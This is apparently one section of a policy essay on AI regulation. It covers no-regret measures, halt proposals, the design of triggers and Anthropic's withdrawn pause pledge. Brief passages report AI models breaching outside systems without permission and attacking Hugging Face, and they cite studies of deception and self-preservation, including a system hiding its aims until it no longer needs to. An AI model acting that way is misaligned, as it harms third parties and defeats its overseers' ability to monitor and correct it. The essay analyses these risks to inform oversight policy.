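A package of no-regret measures can still fail the no-regret test. One reason is that the measures' costs add up while their benefits overlap. Suppose an incident-reporting duty, a yearly audit and a whistleblower law would each prevent 4 units of harm if AI is an ordinary technology, and each costs 3. Each scores +1 alone. But if they mostly reveal the same problems, all three together might prevent only 6 units of harm at a cost of 9, scoring −3. Analysts should therefore score the package as a single option, then remove each measure in turn to see whether the rest scores higher without it.

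### Where the measures get in each other's way

Tight security keeps spies away from a developer's secrets, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice that something is wrong. A member of METR's staff describes this problem in Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. METR was studying the risk of losing control of models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It had to justify its questions in advance, and could not ask anything as open as "describe your training process in detail". For months only a few METR employees could see all the answers. When a wider group discussed what the companies had agreed to release, it raised many points the few had not considered. METR's first exercise inside a company involved a single employee, who hid its progress from his own manager for three weeks.

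A whistleblower law can do little for people who never see the danger. Companies can ease the conflict between secrecy and whistleblowing by protecting some things more tightly than others. Almost nobody needs to copy a model's weights, but many people could usefully read its test results. A developer could stop even its own researchers from copying the weights, while letting all its safety staff and several outside evaluators read and discuss the results. This would make how the model works less secret, and every extra reader is another person a spy could bribe. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a project run by a government, where secrecy would probably be tightest. It recommends formal ways to dissent and emergency channels in addition to whistleblower protection.

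Disclosure creates a different conflict, because published details can help attackers. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends two separate duties. Companies would publish what they can safely reveal, so that academics and campaigners can check it, and send more sensitive details to a government office. A developer might announce that its model gives dangerous help with viruses, but show the questions and answers only to officials. The public then has to trust the officials' judgement, which is a serious problem if officials are the danger.

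Audits can favour large firms. A hypothetical $5 million annual audit would take 1 per cent of revenue from a developer that earns $500 million and 0.01 per cent from one that earns $50 billion. Legislators usually exempt smaller firms, but the threshold can quickly go out of date. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. They would let an agency define which models count and update the definition regularly. Small firms would then be less certain whether the rules will apply to them, and unelected officials would gain power over who has to comply.

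### The objection that these measures are too weak

Someone who expects superintelligence soon may think this effort is going into the wrong measures. The only effective remedies for a severe danger may be very expensive and harmful in every other scenario. In that case, the no-regret test would rule out exactly the measures that matter. The remaining measures would be popular and mildly useful, and politicians could cite them as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

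Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose the kind of measure that fails the test. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and believe that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades.

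The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about five times the coalition's limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (advanced AI chips), or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, limited military strikes against a country that persisted in building superintelligence.

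The coalition would also ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable. Scher and colleagues regret this but consider it necessary, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, too few for the agreement to even monitor.

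Scher and colleagues don't think better defences would be enough. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may get the new tools first. They also oppose waiting for clearer evidence, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how companies train its successors, which requires more intrusive rules.

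The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a slower route to superintelligence instead of a halt. Its "Plan A" is a deal between the United States and China. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, list four principles: countries would prevent AI from rapidly improving itself, make AI research public, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the slowdown reversible. The last principle means destroying data centres built after the deal if the deal collapses, so that a renewed race would not start with far more computing power. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

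Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if the plan goes ahead. One reader of the announcement found the plan too weak because researchers could still share discoveries that make powerful AI cheaper to build.

Invented scores show how far the objection succeeds. Suppose a modest package of measures scores 2 whether or not loss of control is a real danger, while a halt scores 50 if the danger is real and −10 if it is not. Only the package is no-regret. But the halt has the higher expected value once the probability of danger exceeds 20 per cent, and it is also the minimax-regret choice. A legislator who accepts only no-regret measures would reject the halt even if the danger were almost certain. Being no-regret is therefore a good reason to adopt a measure, but it should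 not be a requirement.

### What the modest measures contribute

Both of these drastic plans need the modest measures. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on whistleblowers to find hidden chips and secret research. Their steps for today include sharing information between AI companies and officials, recruiting people who can evaluate threats, and setting up hotlines between the American and Chinese governments. Plan A's incremental steps include protecting whistleblowers, tracking chips, building government expertise, and limiting how companies use their computing power, for example by reserving 80 per cent for customers and 20 per cent for research.

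Supporters of a halt therefore have good reason to want a whistleblower law as well, even if they fear that passing it would exhaust the public's willingness to accept regulation. Scher and colleagues themselves describe a staged route to their agreement that begins with joint declarations and monitoring. Winter and Bullock oppose such a treaty and think it has no realistic chance of adoption soon. They say that people who want one should support less demanding measures in the meantime.

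Drastic measures can also do a lot of harm if their premise is false. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would mean giving up useful AI, imposing costs on industry, risking leaks of secrets and creating powers that governments could abuse. If AI is an ordinary technology, people might go without better medicines for decades to avoid a danger that never existed.

Plan A raises similar worries about surveillance. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that governments would gain physical access to most of what people do with AI, in a world where people use AI to run businesses and political campaigns. One of the people who wrote the plan replied that most alternatives would be worse for privacy, and that the plan could still work with much more private use and without its ban on advanced open models.

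Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that the rules would mainly cover specialised chips, such as the $40,000 H100, and not the ones in phones and laptops. That should reassure people who fear needing a licence for a laptop, but it does not address the fear that officials will read what people ask an AI system. Scher and colleagues also warn that if research continues, ordinary computers could eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous, so the rules might later have to cover them.

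Scher and colleagues also argue that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is near, but if it isn't, citizens would accept the surveillance and get little in return.

Rules written too early may also regulate the wrong things. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that the right AI policies had been hard to design while nobody knew what form AI's largest effects would take.

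### Acting in sequence

A government can adopt the modest package now and commit to a halt if a particular warning sign appears. Suppose the sign appears in time in 70 per cent of cases if the danger is real, and appears as a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases if it is not. The table uses the same invented scores as before.

| | Danger is real | Danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Modest package only | 2 | 2 |
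| Immediate halt | 50 | −10 |
| Package, then a halt if the sign appears | 35.6 | 0.8 |

The sequence has the highest expected value if the probability of danger is between about 3 and 43 per cent, a range that includes the 10 per cent Scher and colleagues use in their argument. But if the sign would appear in time in only 20 per cent of cases, the range shrinks to between 11 and 22 per cent. So people who agree about the probability of danger may still disagree about sequencing because they disagree about whether a warning would come in time.

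There are good reasons to doubt that it would. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies such as deception and self-preservation. It judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence and not a probability. The reviewers could not be confident that the results of any of the studies would apply to real use. They warn that researchers may be unable to get strong evidence about the most dangerous abilities without taking unacceptable risks. Kokotajlo adds that a capable system with the wrong aims might hide them until it no longer needed to.

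A late halt might also achieve less than an early one. Scher and colleagues expect more chips to spread around the world and governments to build secret data centres, which would make an agreement harder to verify. The score of 50 would then be too high for a halt that began only after a warning. Better tests and monitoring would make sequencing more attractive by raising the chance of seeing the warning sign in time.

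### How to write a trigger

A trigger needs an observable sign, a stronger measure that the sign sets off, someone to decide whether the sign has appeared, and a way to end the measure. The table gives three examples, with illustrative time limits.

| Sign | Stronger measure | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased open model gives more help with biological weapons than any published one | Its developer delays publication | Independent testers, with appeal to a court | After six months, unless a court extends it |
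| A model enters outside computers without permission and its developer fails to notice within 24 hours | The developer cuts the model off from the internet | A public testing body, using the developer's logs | After 30 days, unless a court extends it |
| A company's internal models stay more than six months ahead of those it sells | The company limits the computing power it spends on research | A regulator, with a vote by a legislative committee | When the gap falls below three months |

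Plan A shows why a trigger needs a decision-maker named in advance. In one episode of its scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to learn on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree. The plan's critic doubts that either country would sign a deal that settles disputes like this. In nuclear deterrence, the critic argues, radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the equivalent signal in AI would be a panel of experts known for disagreeing. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be a significant improvement on the present.

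A sign that officials can check in a company's logs is better than one that depends on an overall judgement of danger, although it will miss dangers that leave no trace there. Mengesha recommends that organisations also disclose how they would reach a decision once the sign appears, so that others can plan around it. The paper cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing when they were unsure where a catastrophic threshold lay, even though they all preferred not to cross it. This suggests that a rough threshold that everyone knows may work better than a more accurate but disputed one.

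### One trigger from sign to action

The breach of Australia's Medicare portal on 19 June 2026 shows how the second trigger might work, because OpenAI failed to notice it within 24 hours. The company had recorded it by 12 August.

Suppose the law required a report within 72 hours and gave the testing body three more days to check the logs. OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, and on 18 August the body could have ordered it to take the model offline. The order would have expired on 17 September unless independent testers had persuaded a court that the model could still get past its controls. If the order was a mistake, the company would have lost online use of one model for a month.

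But 18 August was 60 days after the breach, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in the meantime. If the company had noticed the breach after two days, the same deadlines would have put the order in force from 27 June to 27 July, a period that includes the attack. The order might have prevented the attack if the same model was involved. This trigger therefore also depends on a duty to monitor.

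False alarms are also easier to accept when an order is short and limited. In the sequencing example, suppose the danger has a 10 per cent probability. The chance of a correct alarm is then 0.1 × 0.7 = 7 per cent, and the chance of a false one is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent, so more than half of all alarms would be false. That is tolerable for an order that disconnects one model for a month, but a poor basis for stopping AI development for decades. A legislature could allow a brief restriction at the first sign of danger and require further evidence before each stronger step, though this would slow the response if the first alarm is correct.

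Longer measures are harder to end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their proposed halt once researchers have solved alignment problems for years and agree that their methods work, among other conditions. The agreement would have no expiry date, though its members would review it every three years and could leave with 12 months' notice. Experts who disagree about the danger today may never agree that it has passed, so a halt on these terms could last much longer than necessary.

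### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Voluntary triggers are also weak because the company that makes the promise can withdraw it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mengesha describes another exception in Anthropic's proposals, which let the company lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of ability without such safeguards.

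Anthropic's old pledge set out a warning sign and a measure to follow it, but the company itself decided whether the sign had appeared and could change the consequences. It would also have borne most of the cost of a pause. Mengesha expects companies in general to resist fixed triggers, because these limit managers' freedom to respond to competitors.

There is a reasonable argument for Anthropic's exception, because a company that pauses alone may let less careful competitors overtake it. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the whole United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A law covering every domestic developer would remove the fear of losing to domestic competitors, but not to foreign ones.

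SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic changed its policy, but it lets developers weaken their frameworks if they disclose the change. A legislature could instead require six months' notice before a company weakens a trigger, so that officials have time to replace the promise with a rule. Companies might respond by promising less from the start, so the law should also set a minimum trigger. A later legislature could repeal that minimum, but would have to do so publicly.

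### When a measure should lose its label

A measure can stop being no-regret over time. It should lose the label if another law now does the same job, since it would then add costs without adding benefits. The same applies if its costs turn out to exceed its benefits in any scenario, or if an amendment changes who it covers or what powers it creates. Analysts also have to repeat the test when a credible new scenario emerges. A measure that loses the label need not be repealed, since it may still be robust.

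Rules tend to outlast their purpose, so somebody has to check them. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. Scher and colleagues propose reviewing their halt every three years, which is more often than some arms-control treaties are reviewed, but say this may still be too slow for AI. For domestic laws, an annual review by a body that does not administer them seems reasonable. The review should answer the following questions.

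1. What did each measure cost, and which problems did it reveal that nobody else would have found?
2. Which developers do the thresholds now miss, and which do they burden for no good reason?
3. Has anyone used the new powers or the information for another purpose?
4. Which triggers went off, which should have, and how long did each take from sign to action?
5. Would the package do better without any of its parts?
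6. Do the scenarios still cover what informed people fear?

For the last question, reviewers could compare their scenarios with someone else's. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a report on policy options for Europe, uses five, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to systems that automate their own improvement. Winter and Bullock say that most of their preparations would become redundant if progress stalled and transformative AI was clearly not on the way. If severe dangers were already appearing, preparation would no longer be enough, and the government would need the stronger measures it had planned.
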